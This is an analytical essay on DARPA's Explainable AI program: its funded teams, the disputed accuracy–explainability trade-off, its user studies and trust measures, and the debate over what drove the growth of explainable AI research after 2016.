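| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments on a trained model to infer causes, presented as a narrative |
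| UCLA | Both | Neural networks combined with structured graphs and logic |
| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Visual and verbal explanations for people testing a game-playing system |
| PARC | Autonomy | A model of human thinking that helps test pilots to understand and train a drone |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | New methods for explaining systems that learn by trial and error |
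| SRI International | Data analytics | Deep networks that show their evidence and justify answers in words |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analytics | Deep networks with explanations based on theories of argument |
| UT Dallas | Data analytics | Models based on probability and logic that users can correct |
| Texas A&M University | Data analytics | Deep networks for predictions and simpler models for explanations |
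| Rutgers University | Data analytics | Training examples chosen to show why a model gave its answer |

Many of the test problems had little to do with military work. Teams planned to use questions about photographs and films, cooking videos, and the computer games StarCraft and Minecraft. DARPA had told applicants that their early problems did not have to relate to defence. This made the research easier for outsiders to follow and reuse, but it also made success on a test weaker evidence that explanations would help an actual analyst.

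Several people on these teams had helped shape the field before the program began, and at least four of the eleven teams included someone whose research DARPA had held up as an example. Trevor Darrell and Zeynep Akata, both on the Berkeley team, had helped develop the method for justifying an answer in words. The solicitation also cited earlier work by David Jensen of the Charles River team, Song-Chun Zhu and Sinisa Todorovic of the UCLA team, and Margaret Burnett and Weng-Keen Wong of the Oregon State team. Carnegie Mellon, SRI, BBN and MIT had all taken part in both of DARPA's speech programs and were involved again, MIT as part of BBN's team.

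This matches Fuchs's finding that managers take their ideas from researchers and then connect those researchers with each other. It need not imply favouritism, since people with promising results are likely to write good proposals. DARPA also added conditions, requiring groups that had only built explanation methods to work with specialists in human-computer interaction and find out whether their explanations helped users. In the terms used for silicon-germanium and GARD, the XAI program began by redirecting existing research.

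### The disputed trade-off between accuracy and explainability

The solicitation asserted an "inherent tension" between how accurately a model predicts and how well people can understand it. Gunning illustrated this at the 2016 briefing with a graph of machine learning techniques, which showed deep learning with high accuracy and low explainability. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, had the reverse. The program aimed to find methods that were both accurate and explainable.

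Gunning sketched the graph without measurements of each technique's explainability, and he marked that axis "notional". Nobody could have supplied the measurements, since DARPA itself described measuring the effectiveness of explanations as "a research challenge in its own right". Explainability also varies within a single technique. A decision tree with six questions, for example, is much easier to follow than one with six thousand. The graph still worked well as a way to present the program, because it turned a general worry about opaque models into a goal that researchers could propose to meet.

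Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the stroke model that DARPA had cited, disputed the trade-off in a 2019 paper. She argued that when data consist of meaningful features, such as a patient's age and medical history, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. For important decisions, she recommended using an interpretable model from the start. She also objected to explaining a black box afterwards. An explanation that matched the original model in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong about what the model does. This objection applies directly to LIME and to model induction in general. Her argument about accuracy is stronger for data like medical records than for photographs and sound, where individual pixels and vibrations mean little. Many of the XAI program's test problems used images or video.

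DARPA's staff also became less certain of the trade-off between explainability and performance. In 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension. By 2021 Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek described it as an assumption the program had made, in line with research results at the time, and reported evidence from the program that explainability can improve performance. They reasoned that training a system to give explanations as well as answers provides extra guidance about what matters in the data. For instance, a network that has to mention the red spot on a woodpecker's head is more likely to learn to detect it. They cautioned that this may not hold in all cases.

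Rudin argued that simple models can often match complex ones, whereas the program's staff reported that complex models can improve when trained to produce explanations. Either claim, if correct, would show that accuracy and explainability need not conflict, but neither shows how often they do. Researchers would have needed to measure explainability to replace the sketch with a real graph. Gunning and Aha concluded that this could not be done automatically and that the program would have to test its explanations on people.

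## How the Explainable AI program tested explanations on people

A user can find an explanation clear and still misjudge the system, or understand the system and do no better at the job. The XAI program therefore needed an account of how explanations help people before it could decide what to measure, and its psychology team supplied one.

### From explanation to appropriate trust

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, set out the team's model as a chain of hypotheses. Good explanations satisfy users and improve their mental models, meaning their understanding of how the system works. A better mental model then helps users perform well with the system and trust it appropriately.

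More trust is not always appropriate. If a drone's route planner is reliable in clear weather but poor in fog, an explanation that makes the operator trust the planner more in all weather does harm, even if the operator rates the explanation highly. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that explanations should raise trust only where that trust is justified.

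Any link in this chain can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own measure. Gunning and Aha listed five, shown here with invented examples for the drone:

| Measure | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria set in advance | Independent judges check that it is clear and precise |
| Satisfaction | The user's own rating of the explanation | The operator rates how complete and useful it seems |
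| Mental model | Whether the user understands the system and can predict it | The operator predicts the route it will choose in fog |
| Task performance | Whether the user succeeds at the task | Evaluators count the missions that succeed |
| Appropriate trust | Whether the user knows when to rely on the system | The operator accepts routes in clear weather and checks them in fog |

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure because it takes only a questionnaire, though the answers show only whether users feel that they understand. Hoffman and colleagues tested their questionnaire by asking 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers whether each statement in it was essential, useful or unnecessary. The average agreement score was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among people with doctorates, below the 0.50 threshold the team cited. Eight volunteers then used the questionnaire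 to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The team concluded that the questionnaire was valid, but this evidence is rather weak.

That feeling is unreliable because people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Researchers can test a user's mental model directly by asking the user to predict the system's next decision, describe how it works, draw a diagram of it, or find mistakes planted in an explanation. They can score a description by comparing it with an expert's. In the team's example, an expert's account of cruise control contains ten concepts, so a user who mentions six of them scores 60% for completeness.

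Hoffman and colleagues recommended using more than one of these methods. In earlier research, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not necessarily predict its behavior better, and people ran a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding it. The second finding complicates the team's model because it shows that people can perform well without good understanding. The team therefore treated the link between understanding and performance as something for the program to test.

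### Four versions of the same task

The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's evaluator, worked with the psychologists on a template for the first round of experiments in autumn 2018. Each development team chose its own problem and had people work on it under four conditions:

1. Without explanation: people use the explainable system, but it gives them only its decisions.
2. With explanation: the system explains every decision.
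3. Partial explanation: the system leaves out some features of its explanations.
4. Control: people use a leading system of the ordinary kind, which cannot explain itself.

The control condition matters because building a system to be explainable may make it less accurate. Suppose that analysts sort 72% of items correctly with the control system, 68% with the explainable system when it gives no explanations, and 76% when it does. The explanations add 8 percentage points, but 4 of those only make up for the weaker system. A researcher who left out the control condition would report twice the real benefit. The partial condition helps to show which feature of the explanation was responsible. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the psychologists' review of earlier research, also called for separate measures of the AI's capability and of how well the user and the AI performed together.

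### Dropping the common problems

DARPA originally planned to compare the teams on common problems in the program's second phase. At the 2016 briefing, Gunning encouraged applicants to suggest problems that might grow into an open, international competition. The result would have closely resembled the common task method in speech research.

By 2019, Gunning and Aha were saying that the developers and the evaluator would select the second-phase problems together, and DARPA eventually dropped the common problems altogether. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) wrote in their retrospective that it had quickly become clear that exploring a variety of approaches across many kinds of problem would be more valuable.

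The explanation is plausible, since a drone operator reviewing a mission and an analyst searching through video need to know different things. But the decision also meant nobody could rank the methods. If one team's explanations improved its users' performance by ten points and another's by five, the difference might come from the tasks or the users. The program ended without a test that could show which of DARPA's three original strategies for making models explainable worked best.

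For the final year, the evaluation team under Eric Vorm developed an "explanation scoring system" to judge the user studies. It covered the choice of task and users, the hypothesis, the explanations and how the system presented them, data collection, and analysis. A high score meant that a study could give a reliable answer, favourable or not. The teams ran the tests, and the government's evaluators did something closer to peer review than in speech research, where they had scored the systems themselves.

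DARPA also didn't get the computational model of explanation it wanted. The 2016 plan called for the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into software that predicted how good and how effective an explanation would be. The team would deliver the software after 24 months and check its predictions against the second-phase results. Developers might then have screened their explanations by computer and tested only the most promising ones on people. Gunning and colleagues called the computational model "a bridge too far". The psychologists instead produced descriptive models, including the chain from explanation to trust, which helped the teams design experiments but couldn't replace testing on people.

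### What the studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to a 2021 talk by Matt Turek, who took over the program from Gunning in 2019 (Turek, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*). Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. People on such sites are cheap and easy to recruit, but few are likely to be intelligence analysts or drone operators.

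Oregon State University ran one of the more informative series of experiments, described in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). In the first, 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. One group saw no explanations, a second saw saliency maps, which highlight what the AI was paying attention to, a third saw bars showing the kinds of reward the AI expected, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. Over two hours, participants tried to predict 14 of the AI's decisions. After each prediction, they saw the actual decision and any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the AI worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

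Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation described the AI significantly better than the group that saw none. The reward bars were more helpful than the saliency maps for predicting the AI's decisions, but results varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and participants showed no sign of improving with practice. The two ways of measuring a mental model thus produced different results, as Hoffman and colleagues had warned they might.

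Dodge and colleagues suspected that people struggled to make sense of the AI because it had no coherent model of the game. They built a second AI that predicted how a game based on StarCraft would unfold and searched through possible moves. Its explanations showed this search as a branching tree. They recruited 22 students who had played strategy games but had no expertise in AI. Half saw the tree, and the other half saw explanations of an AI that did not look ahead, which amounted to a tree with a single level.

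The researchers counted the comments in which a student used an explanation to say something about the AI's reasoning. The 11 students who saw the full tree made 48 such comments, and the 11 who didn't made 20. Ten students who saw the full tree made at least one, compared with five of the others. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small, and the full tree also gave students more to comment on.

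The third idea was the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s as a structured way to learn from an exercise. In Oregon State's version, participants first wrote down what they thought the AI should do over the next few rounds. They watched the rounds, described what had happened and suggested why, then looked at the explanation and said what they would change. The researchers compared people who followed this process with people who had the same explanations but no process, and asked both groups to find flaws in the AI's reasoning.

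Participants who followed the process reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found a significantly larger share of the AI's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Both groups had the same explanations, so the improvement came from how people used them. Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI is a form of education, which depends on what learners do as well as what they see. In 2016, DARPA had counted finding a system's errors, the task in this study, as "extra credit".

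In the talk, Turek also described Berkeley research on a self-driving system that could take advice from users as written rules and change its behaviour to follow them. According to Turek, this raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The program counted higher trust as an improvement only if the system deserved it, and Turek reported that the advice also made the car safer, which would justify at least some of the increase. The finding suggests that people want to correct a system as well as understand it. Gunning and colleagues expected systems that can both give and take explanations to be key to closer cooperation between people and AI.

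Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested explanations on radiologists, a group much closer to DARPA's intended users. They explained an algorithm's answer about whether a scan showed a collapsed lung by presenting well-chosen examples from its training data. The radiologists came to predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. The explanations therefore improved their mental models of the algorithm, but the result leaves open whether they made better diagnoses. A radiologist has to recognise when the algorithm is wrong, and predicting its answer is only part of that.

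Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool to help people find trojans in models from IARPA's TrojAI program. Turek reported that a person using the tool did better than the best automated detectors of September 2020. His comparison did not include people working without the tool, so it does not separate the tool's contribution from the person's.

Turek drew several lessons from the studies as a whole about when explanations help. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough that people needed them, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. Interpreting them also took mental effort, which could make people perform worse. So if an AI is usually right, its users will spend most of that effort on decisions they could safely have accepted.

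These are DARPA's own conclusions about research it funded, and Turek gave no figures to support them. They are more believable because some are unfavorable to the program. They also justify the decision to measure satisfaction and performance separately, since users may prefer explanations even on tasks where explanations slow them down.

### Whether other researchers took up the habit

Gunning and colleagues said the program had shown "definitively" that researchers need carefully designed user studies to evaluate explanations. If other researchers had accepted this, user studies should have become more common. The best evidence up to 2020 is *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), which examined 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of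 the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing. Researchers tested their method on people in 22% of the papers, and used experts in the relevant subject in fewer than a quarter of those (about 16 papers).

The share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%, even as the number of papers grew. The XAI program began in the middle of this period and made no visible difference to the share. Since its first formal evaluations were only in late 2018, any influence on researchers elsewhere might have come too late for the review to detect. Over the same years, researchers became more rigorous, but mostly by using measures that a computer can calculate. Quantitative evaluation became slightly more common, and purely anecdotal evidence became less common.

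They had some good reasons for this. Nauta and colleagues collected several objections to user studies. The most serious is that people judge whether an explanation is plausible but cannot see whether it is true of the model. Participants tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, and may rate a more accurate explanation lower if the network's reasoning is strange. When an explanation looks wrong, they also can't tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong.

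Automated tests can catch some errors in explanations that people miss. In one test, researchers scramble a network's learned parameters and generate the explanation again. If it hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Some saliency maps look much like the output of software that traces the edges of objects, and a viewer may mistake the outline of a bird for evidence that the network recognised the bird. The five measures that Gunning and Aha listed in 2019 included no direct check of this kind, although users who receive a false explanation should do badly at predicting what the system will do. Passing an automated test doesn't show that anyone can use the explanation, so researchers who make claims about both the model and its users need both kinds of test.

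A more recent study found that a far smaller share of papers included tests on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in Scopus, a large research database. They searched the titles and abstracts for terms that suggested tests on people, which left 253 papers. They read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested a method on people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

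That figure is probably much too low. Suh and colleagues searched for words such as "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback", but not for "user study", the usual name for this kind of research. They would also have missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Their total includes papers that mention explainable AI without proposing a new method. They acknowledged that their criteria might be inaccurate, but noted that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. For papers that introduce a method at a leading conference, the 22% found by Nauta and colleagues is a better estimate, because they read the papers instead of relying on a keyword search.

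Suh and colleagues' findings on the 128 papers are harder to dismiss. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Many studies relied on college students, even for tools meant for doctors or pilots, and some had only two or three expert participants. Many only asked people whether they thought the system was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one. DARPA's scoring system checked for these weaknesses, so its standards do not seem to have become normal practice outside the program.

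Some of the program's work outlasted the contracts. Its psychologists continued to publish on how to test AI systems with users. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists a 2023 article on "minimum necessary rigor" among the team's work. DARPA also paid for the XAI Toolkit, a public website that collects the teams' code, papers and reports, along with the program's lessons. Gunning and colleagues hoped it would help anyone who has to check an AI system before deploying it.

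The toolkit makes explanation methods easier to reuse, but it does little to make them easier to test on people. A speech researcher could test a system with only recordings and a scoring program, but someone with a new explanation method still has to recruit participants, design a task and run the experiment. DARPA could require its own teams to do this because it was paying them. Most other researchers published without running such experiments, since they could do so.

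## What caused the growth of explainable AI research after 2016

Few researchers outside the XAI program adopted its practice of testing explanations on people, but thousands published on explainable AI. The number of papers rose steeply in the years after DARPA's August 2016 solicitation. The program may have contributed to this growth, but other developments in the same few years could also have caused it. For example, companies and hospitals began to use deep learning, and the EU passed a data protection law that seemed to require explanations.

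### How many papers there are

Explainable AI papers are hard to count because researchers in many disciplines write them and much of the vocabulary is new. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, searched a large database for papers whose titles and abstracts contained at least two of twenty terms, such as "explainable AI", "interpretability" and "saliency". He added papers from other researchers' lists, then followed citations to find more, and found 5,199 papers up to December 2022. The method favours computer science and well-cited papers, so the true number is probably higher.

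Jacovi concluded that researchers had recently converged on a common set of keywords, which made a keyword search possible. A shared vocabulary is one sign that a field has formed. But his list includes both "interpretable machine learning" and "explainable AI", so the convergence doesn't show that researchers came to prefer DARPA's term.

Other counts vary widely, depending on the database and search terms. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues' *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2026) cites earlier studies of 4,781 and 13,961 publications. Their own search returned exactly 3,000 documents, which suggests a download limit. They kept 1,521 of these, about a twelfth of the 18,254 that Suh and colleagues had found.

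The counts agree better on timing. Shrinivasa and colleagues found very few papers before 2018, slow growth from 2019 and a steep rise after 2020. *The Evolution of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Santana, Souza and colleagues, 2026) also dates the rapid growth from 2018. In September of that year, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), one of the most cited surveys of the subject, called the field a "young and rapidly growing body of research".

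One study suggests that a good part of the early growth in explainable AI came from counting existing work under a new heading. *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* (Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, 2018) found that about a third of contributions came from researchers in fuzzy logic, a branch of AI that uses rules with vague terms, such as "if the room is hot, run the fan fast". Fuzzy logic researchers had valued the readability of such rules long before 2016. Fuzzy logic is not among the planned approaches of DARPA's eleven development teams. Alonso and colleagues wanted closer ties between fuzzy logic and the rest of explainable AI, and a team with other interests might have defined the field differently.

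Explainable AI also acquired the separate meetings one would expect of a research field. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) lists specialised workshops at several major AI conferences and a World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence that began in 2023, two years after DARPA's program ended.

### Allowing for the growth of AI research

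Research on nearly every topic in AI grew after 2016, so a rise in the number of papers on explanation needs a comparison. Suppose, to invent an example, that explainable AI papers triple over some period while all machine learning papers double. The growth specific to explanation is then

growth left to explain = growth in explainable AI papers / growth in all papers = 3 / 2 = 1.5

Any effect DARPA's program had on the amount of explainable AI research must be part of that factor of 1.5, which also includes the effects of every other cause that favoured explanation in particular.

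The actual background growth was much larger than in this example. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the conferences did not meet in 2014, which slightly exaggerates the increase. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that publication accelerated after 2015 in all five subfields studied, and suggests deep learning and the wider availability of data as likely reasons.

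Roughly half of the increase in explainable AI publications between 2022 and 2024 might reflect the general growth of AI research. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 934 publications for 2022 and 1,963 for 2024, 2.1 times as many. Tenfold growth in AI research over ten years averages about 26% a year, or a factor of 1.6 over two years. At that rate, the 934 publications would have grown to about 1,480 without any special interest in explanation. This is only a rough estimate, because the two sets of figures cover different kinds of publication and AI research may have grown faster or slower than its average in those two years.

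None of the counts of explainable AI papers described above makes this adjustment for the years when DARPA's program was running. Jacovi has published his collection, so someone could divide his annual figures by the number of machine learning papers in the same database.

### Five possible causes

Each of the main candidates would leave a somewhat different pattern in the literature:

| Possible cause | Dates | How it would add papers | Pattern to expect |
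|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | From 2012 | More people depend on models they can't follow | Growth in many countries and under every name |
| EU data protection law | Adopted 2016, applied from 2018 | Companies must account for automated decisions | Growth around those dates, especially in Europe and in areas such as lending |
| Free software (LIME and SHAP) | 2016 and 2017 | Explaining a model takes little effort | Many applied papers that use the same few methods |
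| Disputes over biased scores | From 2016 | Critics ask for reasons they can check | Growth in criminal justice, lending and health |
| DARPA's XAI program | Solicitation 2016, research 2017–2021 | Teams get money and the subject gets a name | "Explainable" gains on "interpretable", US growth is faster, and papers slow after 2021 |

These causes could also have reinforced one another, in which case it would make no sense to give each a percentage of the credit.

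### Deep learning

Many researchers see deep learning as the main cause. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 articles and attributed the growth chiefly to the popularity of machine learning, especially deep learning. In their selection, articles were sporadic in the 1970s and 1980s and became "a recognised body of knowledge after 2010", which would put the start of the growth well before DARPA's solicitation. However, they found the articles by searching the first ten pages of Google Scholar results and then following references, so their selection is not a reliable count of the articles published each year.

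Citations provide better evidence. Jacovi lists the ten computer science papers that computer scientists working on explainable AI cite most. Three of them appeared between 2013 and 2015. All three are about explaining the decisions of image classifiers, and two deal specifically with deep networks. Later researchers therefore used work on opaque networks that existed before DARPA asked for it.

Islam, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recorded which kinds of model researchers were trying to explain. Neural networks appeared in 63 studies, followed by models that combine the predictions of many simpler ones, in 21. Fuzzy models and their hybrids with neural networks appeared in 14. Alonso and colleagues had found a much larger role for fuzzy logic in 2018. The two reviews selected papers differently, but the change is what one would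 expect if deep learning was driving the growth.

Deep learning explains the timing less well. Six years passed between the image recognition breakthrough of 2012 and the start of rapid growth. Hospitals and banks needed time to adopt the technology, which may account for the delay, but an explanation that allows for any length of delay is difficult to test. Deep learning also does not explain why researchers would prefer the word "explainable" to "interpretable".

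### The EU data protection regulation

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Under Articles 13 to 15, people subject to certain automated decisions must receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 gives them the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that state the law's purpose, also mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

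Goodman and Flaxman argued that the regulation creates a "right to explanation", but Wachter and colleagues disagreed in 2017. According to Chung and colleagues' summary of the dispute, a recital only helps courts interpret ambiguous parts of a law, and Wachter and colleagues saw no ambiguity in the articles. Wachter and colleagues concluded that people have a right to learn how a system works in general, but not why it made a particular decision. The two rights call for different research. For example, a general description of a credit model might list the factors it uses, while someone refused a loan would want to know which ones affected the decision.

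Researchers cited a right to explanation before courts had ruled on whether the regulation created one. Vilone and Longo wrote that the regulation introduces such a right, and *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) named it as one of the factors behind the field. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits regulation with "an exponential growth in proposed explainability methods". Chung and colleagues expected companies to invest in explainable models to limit their legal risk, even if the explanations made the systems no more accurate or safe. If so, the law could have increased demand for research even if Goodman and Flaxman misread it.

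The GDPR most clearly influenced work on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In an example from Chou and colleagues, someone refused a loan learns that an income above $15,000 would have been enough. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote an early and influential paper on such explanations, with the GDPR in its title, and Jacovi included "counterfactual explanation" among his twenty search terms. These explanations suit people affected by a decision, whereas DARPA's intended users were the analysts and operators who had to act on one.

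The evidence that the law increased the total amount of research is weaker. Jacovi found that explainable AI grew fastest outside computer science in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The GDPR was adopted in 2016 and began to apply in 2018. But LIME and DARPA's solicitation also appeared in 2016, and most papers published that year were probably under way before any of these events. A small increase can also look like a spike when there are few papers to begin with. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, but there are so many laws and programs that almost any date would match one of them.

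The subjects researchers chose don't fit the legal explanation very well either. About half of the roughly 135 entries in the review by Islam and colleagues were not tied to any particular use. Of the rest, 30 were in healthcare, three in finance and three in the judicial system. If the regulation had been the main cause, one would expect more studies of finance.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders since 1974 to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. For some forty years this duty did not produce a literature on the scale of explainable AI, presumably because lenders could usually explain the scoring systems they used. The GDPR may therefore have been important mainly because it arrived at the same time as deep learning, whose models are hard to explain.

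### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which explains a model's individual decisions by altering the input and observing how the output changes, became widely available just as DARPA was looking for proposals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented related work on 23 June 2016 at a workshop on human interpretability in machine learning. They presented LIME itself at a conference that opened on 13 August, three days after DARPA issued its solicitation.

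SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, also gives each part of the input a share of the credit for a decision. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payment fairly among people who have worked together:

contribution of a word = average change in the output when the word is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added

A hypothetical spam filter gives an email a spam probability of 0.20 if it contains neither "free" nor "prize", 0.20 with "free" alone, 0.60 with "prize" alone and 0.90 with both. Adding "free" first leaves the probability unchanged, and adding it after "prize" raises the probability by 0.30, so its contribution is the average, 0.15. Adding "prize" raises the probability by 0.40 if it is added first and 0.70 if it is added second, so its contribution is 0.55. The two contributions add up to 0.70, the difference between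 0.20 and 0.90. An email with twenty different words would have over a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the contributions.

Both methods came with free software that works on many kinds of model. A medical researcher could train a model on patient records, run SHAP on it and publish the result as explainable AI, without inventing a new method or receiving money from DARPA. This would have made such papers much easier to produce.

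According to Jacovi, explainable AI researchers in computer science cite LIME and SHAP more than any other papers in their discipline. LIME receives 1.4% of these citations and SHAP 1.0%, while no other paper receives more than 0.6%. Jacovi also found that explainable AI papers in most other disciplines cite computer science far more than computer scientists cite them. This is what we would expect if methods were spreading from computer science to people who wanted to use them.

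However, papers can cite a tool without using it. In the review by Islam and colleagues, seven studies used SHAP and five used LIME, with one study using both. Many other methods appeared in only one study each. Researchers at that stage seem mostly to have been inventing their own methods, and they would have cited LIME and SHAP as existing methods to improve on. The two tools are therefore a better explanation for the growth of applied work, especially during the steep rise after 2020, than for the growth of the first few years.

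### Disputes over biased scores

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit further crimes. It reported that the software was biased against black defendants, a finding that other researchers disputed. Chou and colleagues name discrimination, along with the GDPR, as a factor behind explainable AI. Their examples include healthcare algorithms that kept minority patients from receiving extra care, and facial analysis software with racial and gender biases.

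They also describe a deep learning model for reading X-rays that had learned to detect a metal token that technicians placed in the picture. Cases like this give developers a practical reason to want explanations, because a model may score well on a test for the wrong reasons, and developers can't detect the problem from its accuracy alone.

These disputes had a visible but small influence on the research. A reply to the ProPublica article is the fourth most cited of the papers that Jacovi's database classifies as psychology. When computer scientists working on explainable AI cite law papers, 44.4% of the citations go to "Accountable Algorithms", but the percentages in Jacovi's list are consistent with a total of only 54 citations, 24 of them to that paper. The law category also misses some legal influence, because the database classifies Goodman and Flaxman's paper as mathematics.

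Some complaints about bias can be addressed without explainable AI. If a company keeps a simple formula secret, the remedy is to publish it. Critics can also test a system for bias by comparing its errors across groups, without knowing how it reaches its decisions. Concern about bias probably made explainable AI research seem more urgent, but it is unlikely to explain most of the papers.

### How surveys came to credit DARPA

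Surveys disagree about the role DARPA's program played. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) lists the program as one reflection of growing interest, along with workshops and panel discussions at AI conferences. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) calls it the "first sign" of an interest that came with deep learning, and dates its launch to 2015. DARPA formulated the program that year, according to Gunning and colleagues, so nobody outside the agency could have responded to it yet.

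Others give DARPA a larger role. *Explainable AI*, a page on the website of the engineering society IEEE, states that the field "acquired its current shape after 2016" with DARPA's program, and that regulatory pressure followed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) claims that the program turned explainable AI into a formal research enterprise by funding methods such as LIME. But LIME cannot have come from that funding, because DARPA had cited it as an example before funding any team.

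Schwalbe and Finzel show how the credit can pass from one survey to another. They cite Adadi and Berrada for the claim that the term XAI became popular after DARPA published a paper about it, which they identify as Gunning and Aha (2019). But Adadi and Berrada's survey came out in September 2018, before that paper was published. The claim may have referred to an earlier DARPA document, and the wrong date may have been introduced with the citation. Schwalbe and Finzel repeated the claim without investigating it, which is normal in a survey mainly about classifying methods.

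All of these works credit DARPA in a sentence or two of background, without any comparison to support the claim. Chou and colleagues name the GDPR and discrimination as factors behind the field. *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (2021) notes that China's 2017 plan for AI development also promoted explainable AI. A dozen surveys that credit DARPA are therefore weak evidence of its influence on the amount of research, particularly if some of them took the claim from others. They are better evidence that researchers associate DARPA with the name "explainable AI".

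### The name and the amount of research

There is fairly good evidence that DARPA influenced the name "explainable AI". Its wording has evidently spread well outside its program, and survey writers use its definition of the subject even when they have no need to mention the program. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), which is about image classifiers, quotes DARPA's statement of its goals, and *XAI for Cybersecurity* (2022) paraphrases the same statement. The IEEE page uses almost the same words in stating that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

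Publication counts also suggest that DARPA's term prevailed. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports 1,963 publications in 2024 for "explainable artificial intelligence" and 64 for "interpretable artificial intelligence". "Trustworthy artificial intelligence", a favourite term of European policymakers, had 76. These counts understate the use of "interpretable", because researchers who prefer that word usually put it in front of "machine learning".

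*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports that 8,097 publications in 2025 combined "machine learning" with "interpretable", the highest figure for any combination it counted. It also states that explainable machine learning overtook interpretable machine learning in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The safest conclusion is that "explainable" is the more common term before "artificial intelligence", as in the title of DARPA's program, while "interpretable" remains common before "machine learning".

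The GDPR also complicates this, because anyone who had read about a "right to explanation" would have had a reason to choose "explainable" without ever hearing of DARPA. The abbreviation XAI is a better indicator of DARPA's influence, because it comes from the 2004 paper on the Army's training game and DARPA's later use of the term, not from the regulation. However, "XAI" also has other meanings. Jacovi found it used as a name for other things even in academic papers, and Santana and colleagues warn that it is ambiguous in Google searches, which some researchers cite as evidence of rising interest in the term.

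DARPA's effect on the amount of research is much harder to see. Its own teams can't have written most of the papers. Twelve teams each publishing an assumed ten papers a year for four years would have produced 480, or about 9% of the papers in Jacovi's collection. Publication also continued to grow quickly after the program ended in 2021. Only one of the entries in the review by Islam and colleagues was in defence, compared with 30 in healthcare. This doesn't rule out an influence, because DARPA let its teams work on civilian problems, but it shows that very few researchers elsewhere adopted DARPA's military purpose.

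DARPA's documents are also absent from the ten most cited computer science papers listed by Jacovi and from the ten most cited articles in Shrinivasa and colleagues' dataset. The second list clearly has gaps, since it omits SHAP too. Citations are an imperfect measure of DARPA's influence, because a researcher may choose the subject for other reasons and then cite DARPA for a definition, or may respond to a DARPA solicitation without citing it.

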